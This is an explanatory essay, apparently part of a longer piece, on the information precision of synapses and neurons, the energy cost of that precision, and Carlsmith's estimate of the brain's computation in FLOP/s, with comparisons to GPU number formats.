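A larger map of mouse visual cortex gives reason to doubt that all the variation in synapse size stores information. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 neurons of one type. The model that best fit their sizes adds a two-valued part, which makes a synapse either small or large, to a continuous part, which varies its size around that value. The typical large synapse had about 4.5 times the spine volume of the typical small one.

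In 160 cases, two neurons shared exactly two synapses. If one synapse was in the large state, the other usually was too, but the continuous parts of their sizes were not correlated. The continuous variation may therefore be mostly spontaneous fluctuation, with the neurons' shared activity determining only whether a synapse is small or large. Each synapse would then carry at most one bit. About 77% of all the synapses were in the small state, which lowers the maximum to 0.8 bits.

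The findings from mouse cortex and rat hippocampus could both be correct. Bartol and colleagues studied pairs of synapses a few micrometres apart on the same dendrite, while the mouse pairs were typically 46 micrometres apart and included synapses on different branches. Activity can differ between branches of the same neuron, so distant synapses may have had different histories. The evidence for two separate states is fairly weak. It was statistically significant among the paired synapses (p = 0.04), but the two peaks disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included a broader population of cortical synapses.

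The assumption behind all the paired measurements is that shared activity determines synapse size. If so, two synapses between the same axon and neuron should grow and shrink together. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) tested this in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*. They grew rat cortical neurons in a dish, attached a fluorescent label to a protein whose amount tracks synapse size, and took images every half hour for days.

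Across 92 such pairs, the average correlation between their size changes was only 0.17, compared with 0.06 for synapses from different axons. Dvorkin and Ziv attributed about 40% of the change to the synapse's own history of activity, 10% to processes affecting the whole cell and 50% to spontaneous changes in individual synapses. Over two days, a synapse's largest and smallest sizes differed by an average of 37% of its mean size, about twice the step between neighbouring sizes in the 26-size estimate. A synapse that fluctuates this much can't hold 26 distinct values for long. Neurons in a dish may be less stable than neurons in an animal, although Dvorkin and Ziv cite similar fluctuations in adult mouse cortex.

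### Two strengths or a graded scale

*A Memory Frontier for Complex Synapses* (Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) cites experiments suggesting that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths, equivalent to one bit. In these experiments, physiologists stimulate what appears to be a single synapse and see its strength jump once instead of rising gradually.

Lahiri and Ganguli mathematically analyzed synapses whose internal chemistry has more states than their strength does. Two such synapses can be equally strong but differ in how readily the next event will change them. Lahiri and Ganguli proved an upper limit on how strongly and how long a population of synapses can retain a memory. This limit is proportional to the number of internal states and to the square root of the number of synapses. Describing how a synapse learns may therefore take several bits, even if its strength takes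 only one.

Enoki and colleagues (2009) found evidence against strictly two-valued synapses. In *Expression of Long-Term Plasticity at Individual Synapses in Hippocampus Is Graded, Bidirectional, and Mainly Presynaptic*, they used a laser microscope to detect successful releases at single synapses in slices of rat hippocampus. Individual synapses could strengthen or weaken by degrees, almost entirely through changes in the probability of release. The size of a successful response hardly changed.

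Graded change means that a synapse can have more than two strengths, but it doesn't establish how many. If the strength lies mainly in the release probability, reading it also takes time, because separating a probability of 0.2 from one of 0.3 by two standard deviations takes about 75 spikes.

### Precision in whole neurons

A neuron combines its inputs in its membrane voltage, which serves as the running total in a multiply-accumulate. In his textbook *Biophysics of Computation* (1999), Christof Koch put the resolution of this voltage at 6 to 7 bits, or 64 to 128 levels. Over the previous section's example range of 64 millivolts, the levels would be 0.5 to 1 millivolt apart. By that section's standard, the noise could be no larger than about a quarter of a millivolt.

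The neuron then turns the voltage into spikes. To test how reliably it does this, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into a neuron in slices of rat cortex. Spike timing varied between repeats when the current was constant, but was reproducible to within less than a millisecond when the current fluctuated as natural synaptic input does. The spike-generating machinery therefore adds little noise. But injecting current bypasses the synapses, where much of the randomness arises.

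*Sensitivity to Perturbations In Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (London et al., 2010) estimated, in living rats, the small chance that one extra input makes a receiving neuron fire an extra spike, then multiplied it by the number of neurons that a typical cell contacts. By this estimate, one added spike leads to about 28 more in the cells it reaches. Each of those can cause further spikes, so a tiny disturbance spreads through the cortex.

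This approach avoids the problem, described in the previous section, that apparent noise may be a signal nobody recorded. An arbitrary added spike carries no information about the outside world, so the variation it causes must be noise. London and colleagues calculated that such amplification produces voltage noise of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, roughly ten times or more what Koch's figure would allow in the 64-millivolt example. The 64-millivolt range would then have room for only four to seven levels, or 2 to 3 bits. The estimate comes from multiplying a very small probability by a large number of contacts, so a modest error in the probability would change it considerably.

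London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates instead of exact spike times, which could carry much more information. If a neuron fires at random once per second on average, its spikes can convey at most 11 bits per second to a receiver that places each spike to the nearest millisecond, but at most about 1.9 bits per second to one that only counts the spikes in each second. Mainen and Sejnowski showed that a neuron can time its spikes precisely, but whether the cortex can use that precision depends on how much noise the rest of the network adds.

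### Stored, transmitted and learning bits

Stored bits measure how many different strengths a synapse can hold. An anatomist can read these bits from the synapse's structure, but the brain has to retrieve them through spikes. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly distinguishes what an ideal observer could read from what a network can store and safely retrieve. It also counts information in the choice of which neurons to connect. Choosing one target out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, however imprecise the resulting synapse is.

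One memory can be spread over many connections, so the number of bits stored per synapse also doesn't show how precisely the brain stores a particular memory. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) therefore develops a way to calculate the information held by single connections, pairs and larger groups in a model of associative memory.

Transmitted bits measure the information a spike delivers to the receiving neuron. Each release site transmits at most one bit per spike (see the previous section), even if the synapse stores its release probability to five bits.

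Learning bits are the precision needed to record small changes. Suppose a synapse's possible strengths are 17% apart and an experience should strengthen it by 1%. The synapse could ignore the change, keep a chemical tally of such changes until they add up to 17%, or jump a whole step with a probability of about 6%. The tally takes extra bits that don't appear in the synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues suggest the enzyme CaMKII as a candidate for keeping this tally, which would accumulate calcium signals over minutes to hours before the spine changes size.

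To match the brain, a GPU running a trained network needs to reproduce only the part of each stored weight that affects what the rest of the brain does. That part can't exceed the stored bits, so a 5-bit format with suitable spacing would cover the 4.7-bit estimate, and 1 to 3 bits would cover the lower estimates. One bit per spike is the wrong figure for the weight format, because permanently rounding every weight to one bit would destroy differences that the brain can recover by averaging. The running total of weighted inputs, whose closest biological equivalent is the membrane voltage, needs its own precision. The precision needed for learning matters when the comparison includes training.

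| Quantity | Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored synapse size, rat hippocampus | At least 4.7 bits (26 sizes) | Bartol and colleagues: 17 matched pairs and a 69% detection threshold | Measures size, not transmission; sensitive to the largest spine |
| Same tissue, re-analysed | 4.1 to 4.6 bits (24 sizes) | Samavat and colleagues: bins based on ten pairs | Half the matched pairs differ by more than a bin |
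| Spine volume and area, several mammals including humans | 2 to 3 bits | Karbowski and Urban: entropy of published sizes | Depends on the assumed smallest meaningful difference |
| Size shared by paired synapses, mouse cortex | Up to 1 bit | Dorkenwald and colleagues: 160 pairs of synapses | Two peaks disappear in a broader population |
| Strengths produced by learning | From two strengths (1 bit) to a graded scale | Experiments cited by Lahiri and Ganguli; single-synapse imaging by Enoki and colleagues | Graded change doesn't give a number of levels |
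| One response at a release site | At most 1 bit | Release either succeeds or fails | Says little about the average over many spikes |
| Membrane voltage | 6 to 7 bits | Koch's textbook estimate | Network noise could reduce it to 2 to 3 bits |
| Spike timing | Repeats to within 1 millisecond | Mainen and Sejnowski: current injected in brain slices | Bypasses noisy synapses and the working network |
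| Effect of one added spike | About 28 further spikes; 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts of noise | London and colleagues: recordings in living rats | Multiplies a very small probability by many contacts |

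## Whether the brain's precision is variable

The estimates in the previous section range from less than one bit to seven. One explanation is that the brain has no fixed bit width and uses energy for precision only where and when the benefit justifies it. It is fairly easy to show that precision differs between synapses and neurons and changes over time. There is less evidence that these differences arise because the brain puts more energy into the signals that matter most.

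### Three ways to become more exact

A synapse transmits more precisely if it has more release sites or a higher probability of release at each one. By the earlier formula, a synapse with five sites and a release probability of 0.5 carries about 1.3 bits per response. Doubling the number of sites gives 1.7 bits, and raising the probability to 0.9 instead gives 2.8. Larger synapses have more sacs ready to release, so growth tends to make transmission more precise. Growth doesn't seem to make the stored strength more precise, since Bartol and colleagues found that matched pairs of small synapses agreed as closely as matched pairs of large ones.

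A receiving neuron can also average the signals of many neurons, or wait for more spikes from the same one. Either way, each extra bit of precision takes four times as many neurons or spikes, and waiting is often too slow. Sriram, Li and colleagues found in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (2019) that mice judging the orientation of a pattern reach their best performance in under 100 milliseconds. A neuron that fires ten times a second sends about one spike in that time. Single neurons in the visual cortex responded sparsely and unreliably to barely perceptible patterns, but combining the responses of multiple neurons quickly improved accuracy.

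The three methods also differ in how fast they work. A synapse may need minutes or hours to grow, while a receiver can wait for a few more spikes at any time. A synapse can also change faster than it grows. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (Stone, 2026) mentions that when spikes arrive in quick succession, each one releases more neurotransmitter, and the synapse temporarily transmits more bits.

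### What reliability costs a synapse

Some synapses transmit almost without failure, so biology can make at least some synapses reliable. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy efficient synapses* (Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) proposes that most synapses stay noisy because reliability takes energy. The paper derives how four energy requirements grow as a synapse reduces the standard deviation of its response while keeping the mean the same. Halving the standard deviation adds about one bit of precision, so the formulas can be used to work out how much more energy each added bit requires.

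| Source of the cost | Why reliability increases it | Cost multiplier for one more bit |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out calcium | A higher release probability needs more calcium to enter | 1.4 |
| Maintaining sac membranes | Many small sacs have more surface than a few large ones | 1.6 |
| Actin, the filaments that hold sacs in place | Many small sacs need more filament | 2.5 |
| Transporting sacs | The cost rises with the number of sacs | 4 |

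Only the energy used for transport quadruples with each added bit of precision, as it would with averaging. The energy for other processes rises more slowly, so a synapse may be able to gain a bit of precision with less energy than averaging would require. But these multipliers apply to each process separately, not to the synapse's total energy use. A large part of that total depends on the mean size of the synapse's response, which the calculation holds fixed.

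Malkin and colleagues then put the costs into artificial networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each weight had a mean and a standard deviation, and the network drew its value at random from the distribution they defined. Training penalised wrong answers, large weights and reliable weights. In one version all weights had the same amount of noise, and in the other, training could set each weight's noise separately. Separate noise levels gave considerably better accuracy for the same reliability penalty, although the average noise hardly changed. The gain came from putting less noise on the weights where a small error did the most damage.

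The trained networks also had less noise on connections that received more input and on those that changed more slowly during learning. Both patterns agree with measurements of real synapses. This is the best support for the idea that the brain allocates precision economically, but it is indirect. The networks did one simple task, each used only one of the four costs, and nobody knows the relative sizes of those costs in a real synapse.

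A different model suggests that noise saves energy only if the network can learn how noisy each synapse should be. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, a digit-recognition network that learned each synapse's release probability used less energy than a network without noise. A network with the same fixed release probability at every synapse used more energy than the noiseless one.

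Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, looked for the same economy in real synapses. They used five published data sets from visual cortex and hippocampus, which recorded the mean and variance of a synapse's response before and after a change in its strength. Their model has two costs, one for calcium pumping and a smaller one for maintaining sacs. The cheapest way to use extra energy is then to increase the number of release sites in proportion to the energy, and the odds of release, p/(1−p), in proportion to its fourth power. The signal-to-noise ratio is the product of the two, so it grows as the fifth power of the energy:

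S ∝ E × E⁴ = E⁵

Doubling the energy would multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by 32, and one more bit of precision would take only about 32% more energy. Precision rises this steeply with energy because release that is nearly certain has almost no randomness left.

Malkin and colleagues inferred the energy in this formula, in arbitrary units, from the mean and variance of the responses. They did not measure how much energy the synapses used. The fifth power comes from the cost formula they chose, so a different formula would give a different exponent. The model predicted the variance after a change in strength better than two simpler rules, including one that kept the energy constant. The inferred energy rose in most synapses, and it rose more where the strength had changed more.

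The law must also fail at some point, because it assumes that every sac produces a response of the same size. Stone notes that the relative variation in the response to a single sac can reach 50%. With that much variation, five sites that released every time would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, or about 2.2 bits, and using more energy on release could not improve it.

The most direct evidence about the energy needed per bit comes from experiments by Harris and colleagues, which Stone reanalysed. Harris and colleagues changed the conductance of synapses (how much current each one passes) on the path from the eye to the visual cortex, and measured how much information got through. More conductance always gave more information per second. But information per joule was highest at the synapse's natural conductance, and fell to 62% of the maximum at half that conductance and to 73% at three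 times it. These synapses could therefore be more precise than they are, but they would use more energy per bit.

Stone's model of relay synapses from the eye gives up to 3.58 bits per spike, close to an independent measurement of 3.6. None of its parameters were fitted to the efficiency data, but it assumes that efficiency peaks at the natural conductance, so part of the agreement is guaranteed. The figure may not hold for ordinary cortical synapses, which were earlier estimated at one or two bits.

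### Visual cortex in hungry mice

If precision uses energy, the brain might reduce it when food is scarce. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki et al., 2022) tested this in male mice. One group received limited food for two to three weeks, until the mice fell to 85% of their original weight, while a control group ate freely. All the mice ate until they were full before the recordings, so that short-term hunger wouldn't affect the results.

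While the mice watched films of natural scenes, the excitatory currents into neurons in the visual cortex were 29% smaller in the food-restricted group. Neurons use energy to pump out the ions these currents bring in, so the energy used for this also fell by 29%. Excitatory currents account for about 57% of the energy that grey matter uses for electrical signals, so the reduction was roughly a sixth of that total. Imaging of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, confirmed that the food-restricted mice used it more slowly.

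The neurons nevertheless fired as often as before, despite the weaker currents, because they had become easier to excite. Their electrical resistance was 22% higher, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike. These changes also amplified random fluctuations in the voltage. Neurons in this area respond most strongly to edges at one preferred angle, and in the hungry mice they fired in response to a 32% wider range of angles.

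Padamsey and colleagues then tried to tell from the neurons' activity which scene a mouse was watching. They distinguished scenes from different environments equally well in both groups, but distinguished similar scenes less well in the food-restricted mice. The results were comparable in a swimming test, where the mice had to choose between two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The groups did equally well when the patterns differed by 10 degrees, but the food-restricted mice did worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

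The loss was a regulated response, not simply the result of a fuel shortage. Food restriction had lowered the mice's leptin, a hormone that fat tissue produces, and ten days of leptin supplements restored their visual coding while they remained on restricted food. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024) found that orientation selectivity fell by 27% in males and 13% in females, but only the drop in males was statistically significant. The females had also kept most of their leptin. The experiment may have been too small to detect a smaller effect in females.

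This is good evidence that a mammal's cortex can give up precision to save energy, but the loss was small and slow. If the number of angles a neuron can distinguish falls in proportion to the 32% broadening, the loss is about 0.4 bits. It took weeks of weight loss and affected the visual cortex generally, so it doesn't show that the brain can shift precision between tasks from moment to moment. The extra variability came from inside the receiving cells. The synaptic currents were weaker but no noisier relative to their size, so the experiment isn't evidence that individual synapses became less precise.

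The brain as a whole also doesn't seem to use much more energy when a task demands more of it. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, call its energy use remarkably stable across different modes of activity. If precision does change from moment to moment, most of the extra energy for higher precision probably has to come from elsewhere in the brain.

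### Pooling thousands of neurons

The gain from pooling can be much larger. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice viewing striped patterns. They fitted a weight to each neuron so that the weighted sum of the activity indicated the pattern's angle, then tested the sums on new trials. The sums could distinguish angles as little as 0.35 degrees apart, or 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas.

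In the team's recordings of about 20,000 neurons, one neuron's response to one picture had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 0.13, which is only about 0.09 bits by the Gaussian formula. Striped patterns repeat every 180 degrees, so if the 0.35-degree threshold held at every angle, the whole population could distinguish about 500 orientations, or 9 bits. This standard is looser than the one used earlier for synapses, but the gap between 0.09 and 9 bits is too large for that to matter much.

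The mice themselves did much worse. Stringer and colleagues compare the neural threshold with a behavioural one of 29 degrees, which is almost 100 times larger and allows about six orientations, or 2.6 bits. The task may explain part of this gap. In Padamsey's swimming test, well-fed mice did better than hungry ones at 7.5 degrees, so they must have been able to use differences far smaller than 29 degrees. A behavioural threshold of 7.5 degrees would still be about 20 times the neural one.

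The experimenters could fit their weights to thousands of labelled pictures, but that probably doesn't explain their advantage over the mouse, because simple learning rules that updated the weights after each picture did almost as well. Stringer and colleagues conclude that later stages of processing, not noise in the visual cortex, limit the animal's judgement. They suggest that the brain may use the precise signal for some other computation. If it doesn't, the mouse has precision it never uses, which would count against the claim that brains are only as precise as they need to be.

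Pooling works this well only if the neurons' errors aren't all in the same direction. When the team treated the errors as independent, the typical error in the estimated angle was 2.3 degrees. Using weights that accounted for correlations reduced it to 1.0 degree. Shared noise can therefore do less harm if the receiver weights its inputs this way. According to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, correlations between neurons can increase, decrease or leave unchanged the information a population carries.

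Noise is harder to remove if it enters before the signal spreads across many neurons. The visual cortex has far more neurons than the pathway that supplies it, but *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that the cortex can't have more information than it receives. An error in the input travels with the signal and reaches every neuron that could have corrected it.

Researchers disagree about how soon this limit sets in. Stringer and colleagues saw no sign of it. *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021) contrasts their result with studies in which information levelled off in populations of hundreds or thousands. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* falls in between, predicting from recordings of hundreds of neurons that tens of thousands hold 95% of the information about the direction of a moving pattern.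 Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the 50,000-neuron study, suspects that the other studies recorded too few neurons, according to Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021). That is plausible, because a larger recording with more pictures can detect finer differences. Either way, pooling has a limit, and the fourfold rule is a poor guide to the resources a bit requires near it.

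### Noise that may not be noise

Some of the variation in these experiments could be a signal about something else. *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* describes recordings of about 10,000 mouse neurons in which the animal's behaviour explained about 35% of the variation across the population. Not counting that share as noise would add at most 0.3 bits to the estimate for a neuron. Other unrecorded signals could add more, but they would have to explain most of the remaining variation to change the estimate by even one bit. If this variation is signal, the neurons would also be carrying several signals at once, which makes it harder to call any of them redundant.

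The randomness could also be useful. According to sampling theories, the brain represents uncertainty by letting its activity vary. If a shape in the dark is probably a cat but could be a bag, the activity would match the pattern for "cat" most of the time and the pattern for "bag" some of the time. The spread of activity would then indicate how sure the brain is, so removing the noise would also remove that information. Synapses could similarly respond more noisily when the right strength is less certain.

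Measuring how noisy synapses are can't settle whether they track their own uncertainty. A synapse that did so by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, should be noisier when it receives less input and learns faster. The energy-saving synapses in Malkin and colleagues' networks had this pattern too, although the networks weren't trained to represent uncertainty. Evolution may have arrived at Bayesian inference by saving energy, or energy-saving synapses may only look as if they use Bayes' rule.

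If the brain's randomness is useful, a GPU simulation could reproduce it without drawing a random number for every synaptic event. The independent errors of thousands of synapses add up to something close to a bell curve, whose variance is the sum of their variances. A program could add up the means and variances separately and then draw one random number for each neuron, which would take about two operations per synaptic event instead of one.

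The precision of the neurons that locate sounds is better described as a fixed requirement than as something the brain adjusts. These neurons compare when a sound reaches each ear, and for a human head the difference is always less than a millisecond. The circuit can't become more exact by waiting, because the timing is the signal, and it would locate sounds poorly if it were much less exact. A model of it would need shorter time steps, and so more updates of each neuron, but the number of synaptic events would be the same.

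### Changing precision on a GPU

In the comments under Cannell's essay, one commenter suggested that neurons might be harder to repurpose and rearrange than transistors, which would make it misleading to compare synaptic operations with FLOPs. Cannell called this nonsense. He wrote that a GPU can't rearrange its internal circuits to change precision or reallocate operations, while a brain does so by shrinking, enlarging and growing synapses.

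The commenter replied that a GPU can multiply matrices, including sparse ones (mostly zeros), at various precisions. Cannell thought rearrangement mattered because intelligence requires a search through many possible circuits. The commenter thought evolution had done most of that search and stored the results in DNA.

Both are right about the hardware. A GPU's circuits are fixed at the factory, but they support several number formats, and a program can choose among them for each calculation. The chip usually does more operations per second in the narrower formats, so a program can trade precision for speed. Cannell's objection holds for anything beyond these built-in options. A GPU without a 5-bit format has to store a 5-bit weight in a wider one, and it can't turn unused 32-bit circuits into extra 4-bit ones.

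Mixed-precision software uses different precisions within a single network. It might store most weights in 4 bits, keep a sensitive layer in 8, and hold the running totals in 16 or 32 so that small contributions don't disappear in rounding. This reproduces the most useful part of variable precision, using more bits where errors do the most damage. Software can also build wider numbers from narrow ones. An 8-bit number can be split into two 4-bit halves, so four 4-bit multiplications and some additions can replace one 8-bit multiplication.

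Each synapse can differ in precision from its neighbour, but software normally sets one precision for a whole layer or block of weights. GPUs are fast because they do the same operation on many numbers at once, which would be harder if each weight had its own number of bits. Software therefore usually gives every weight in a block as many bits as the one that needs the most.

Using the highest precision for every synapse wastes only a modest amount of memory and time if synapses are as imprecise as the measurements suggest. In the earlier example, one synapse in ten had 8 bits and the rest had 4, for an average of 4.4. Storing all of them in 8 bits would take 1.8 times as much memory as storing each at its own precision. If 8-bit operations run at half the speed of 4-bit ones, using them throughout would at most double the time. Mixed precision leaves out the noise and any changes in precision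 as the network runs, unless the programmer adds them.

### The effect on the number of operations

Variable precision mostly changes how many bits an operation needs, not the number of operations. A synapse that gains release sites still handles one event when a spike arrives, and a model can still represent that event with one addition, using a more exact weight. Neurons in the food-restricted mice coded less exactly but fired at the same rate, so estimating computing power from spikes would have produced the same result for them as for the well-fed mice.

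When precision comes from pooling, a count of synaptic events probably overstates the number of operations a machine would need. If 64 neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has three more bits of precision than any one of them. A machine could store that average as a single number with three extra bits, and do one operation where the brain does 64. Similarly, for averaging over time, a machine could use one 4-bit number in place of the 51 spikes that the earlier synapse needed to convey its strength to four bits, provided that the timing of the spikes doesn't matter.

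Dividing the whole brain's total by 64, or by any such number, would be a mistake because neurons that are copies of one another for judging an angle may carry different information about movement. The mouse recordings suggest that many do. We don't know how much of the brain consists of replaceable copies, so we don't know how large the reduction should be.

The increases are easier to bound. Reproducing the noise would roughly double the work per synaptic event, and using one wide format instead of a mixture might double the time again. Together these come to a factor of four, and a machine that only has to perform the brain's tasks may need neither. Adjusting synapses as they grow or shrink adds little, since those changes take minutes or longer while spikes arrive every second. One operation per synaptic event, with a weight of up to 8 bits, is still a reasonable allowance for synapses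 whose precision varies, and may be more than needed, given pooling.

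## Counting the brain's operations

If one synaptic event takes one operation with a weight of up to 8 bits, the brain's total depends on how many events occur each second and on what else a model has to compute. Carlsmith addressed both questions in 2020. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. He counted the operations a model would need for processing spikes that arrive at synapses, determining whether each neuron fires, learning, and reproducing the brain's less familiar kinds of signal.

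### Synaptic events per second

The human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. The average firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These recordings may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them.

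Energy sets a tighter limit. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex can afford an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose every parameter so as to underestimate the energy a spike uses, the figure rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body. Carlsmith gives this evidence the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

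10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10¹³ events per second

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁵ events per second

The upper figure may combine a number of synapses per neuron and a spike rate that can't occur together. Much of the energy for a spike is used at the synapses it reaches, so a brain with more synapses per neuron can produce fewer spikes with the same energy. Carlsmith mentions that the brain's limited energy might rule out some combinations, but he doesn't narrow his range to reflect this.

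Older estimates often assumed that neurons fire around 100 times per second. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection. At one calculation per second, his total would fall from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴. Carlsmith found published estimates ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mostly because they assumed different synapse counts and firing rates. Nearly all of them were made by counting spikes at synapses, so they don't confirm one another, and those estimates are all wrong if that method is wrong.

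Carlsmith allows one addition for each spike that reaches a synapse. Artificial networks use a multiply-accumulate, which is two FLOPs, but the input they multiply resembles a firing rate, which takes several spikes to convey. Each spike should therefore require fewer than two FLOPs. He guesses that 8 bits of precision are adequate, based on estimates ranging from a quarter of a bit stored per synapse to 7 bits for the membrane voltage. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s for synaptic transmission.

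### Deciding when to fire

The neurons' own calculations are a significant part of the total, even though there are at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. Each synapse receives a spike only once every 1 to 10 seconds, while a typical simulation updates each neuron 1,000 times a second or more, so there are roughly as many neuron updates as spikes reaching synapses.

The cost then depends on the model of the neuron. The table gives Carlsmith's figures for three of them, scaled up to 10¹¹ neurons.

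| Model | What it computes | Operations per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Passes on the summed input if it is positive, otherwise gives zero | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | Two equations for the voltage and its recovery after a spike | 13 every millisecond | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | The separate ion currents that produce a spike | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | About 10¹⁷ |

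Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. Izhikevich claims that his model can produce the same range of firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation. Simple models have also predicted real spikes fairly well. In one review of experiments on cells in a dish, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex.

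Those experiments injected current into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do. Researchers also don't know how accurate a prediction has to be, because they don't know what task most neurons contribute to. Carlsmith compares this to predicting a conversation's volume and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

Updating every neuron at every time step may also be unnecessary. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out which spikes they would have caused. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate counted the operations needed to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond each time a neuron fires. At one spike per second, that is 1,200 operations per second for each neuron, or about 10¹⁴ per second for the brain instead of 10¹⁷.

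Carlsmith stops specifying a bit width after his figure for synapses, and 8 bits wouldn't be enough for all of these models. Suppose a program stores the membrane voltage in 8 bits over a range of 64 millivolts, so each level is 0.25 millivolts wide. A voltage rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond changes by only 0.1 millivolts in each Hodgkin–Huxley time step. If the program rounds to the nearest level after every step, the stored voltage never changes. With 16 bits, the levels are about 0.001 millivolts apart, which is fine enough to record each step. The real voltage may have only 6 or 7 effective bits, but a calculation that adds up many small changes needs more precision than its result. The 10¹⁷ figure therefore can't be read as 8-bit FLOP/s.

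### Learning and other signals

A count of the brain's operations should include learning because the brain learns new tasks, though it could use what it already knows without most of that learning. The slowest changes need few operations per second. By most counts, adult humans grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and adult mice replace only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines in two weeks. Changes in synaptic strength can be much faster, and some depend on differences of a few milliseconds in spike timing.

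Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, so Carlsmith compares several candidates:

- **Hebbian rules** strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. They take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update.
- **Gradient descent**, the usual method for training artificial networks, works backwards from an error to find how each weight should change. It roughly doubles the cost of running the network.
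- **The Benna–Fusi model** gives each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning is less likely to erase old memories. It might multiply the cost by 2 to 30.
- **Second-order methods** also calculate how the error curves as the weights change. They would cost far more, but Carlsmith found nobody who argued that the brain uses them.

Experts he consulted were sympathetic to a budget of 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, and he adopts that range. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagreed, suggesting that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. Energy use weakly supports a low figure. Lennie attributed more than half of the cortex's energy to ordinary signalling, so if operations were proportional to energy use, adding learning would less than double the total. But a process that uses little energy can still take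 many operations to simulate.

The remaining signals probably add less. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, but a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one sac of them, and they spread to whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but one estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

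Electrical synapses let current flow directly and continuously between cells, so a model may have to update them 1,000 times a second. At that rate, they would dominate the count unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith says he leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as minor.

### The total and its probabilities

Carlsmith estimates that synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning each take roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For synaptic transmission, the upper end allows 100 operations per event instead of one. Adding the three ranges would triple both ends, but he considers that misleadingly precise and uses the same range for the whole brain. He calls his choices of low and high values "neither principled nor fully independent". He started from one FLOP per event and noticed that 100 would cover most of the complications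 he knew of.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. His median for a model of the kind he describes is also around 10¹⁵, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. These probabilities are subjective. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than their colleagues do.

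The 10²¹ figure comes partly from the Landauer limit. A brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An 8-bit operation that overwrites its inputs erases at least 8 bits, which gives a maximum of about 9 × 10²⁰ operations per second. An efficient digital multiplier erases far more, about 8n² bits for an n-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second at 8 bits and 5 × 10¹⁹ at 4 bits.

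The Landauer limit doesn't set a strict upper bound on the FLOP/s required, because the brain doesn't do FLOPs. A physical process could erase one bit and still take thousands of FLOPs to imitate. Carlsmith also relies on the judgement, shared by several physicists, that the brain's useful steps each dissipate far more energy than the Landauer minimum. A single cortical spike dissipates at least ten billion times that minimum.

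### Randomness and idle synapses

Randomness is probably the complication that adds the fewest operations. Drawing one random number per neuron means about two operations per synaptic event instead of one, as calculated earlier. Carlsmith likewise guesses that randomness adds little, since the probability distribution for neurotransmitter release is simple and many working models leave randomness out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways. If it does, the count could be higher, but De Schutter's comment isn't evidence that it does.

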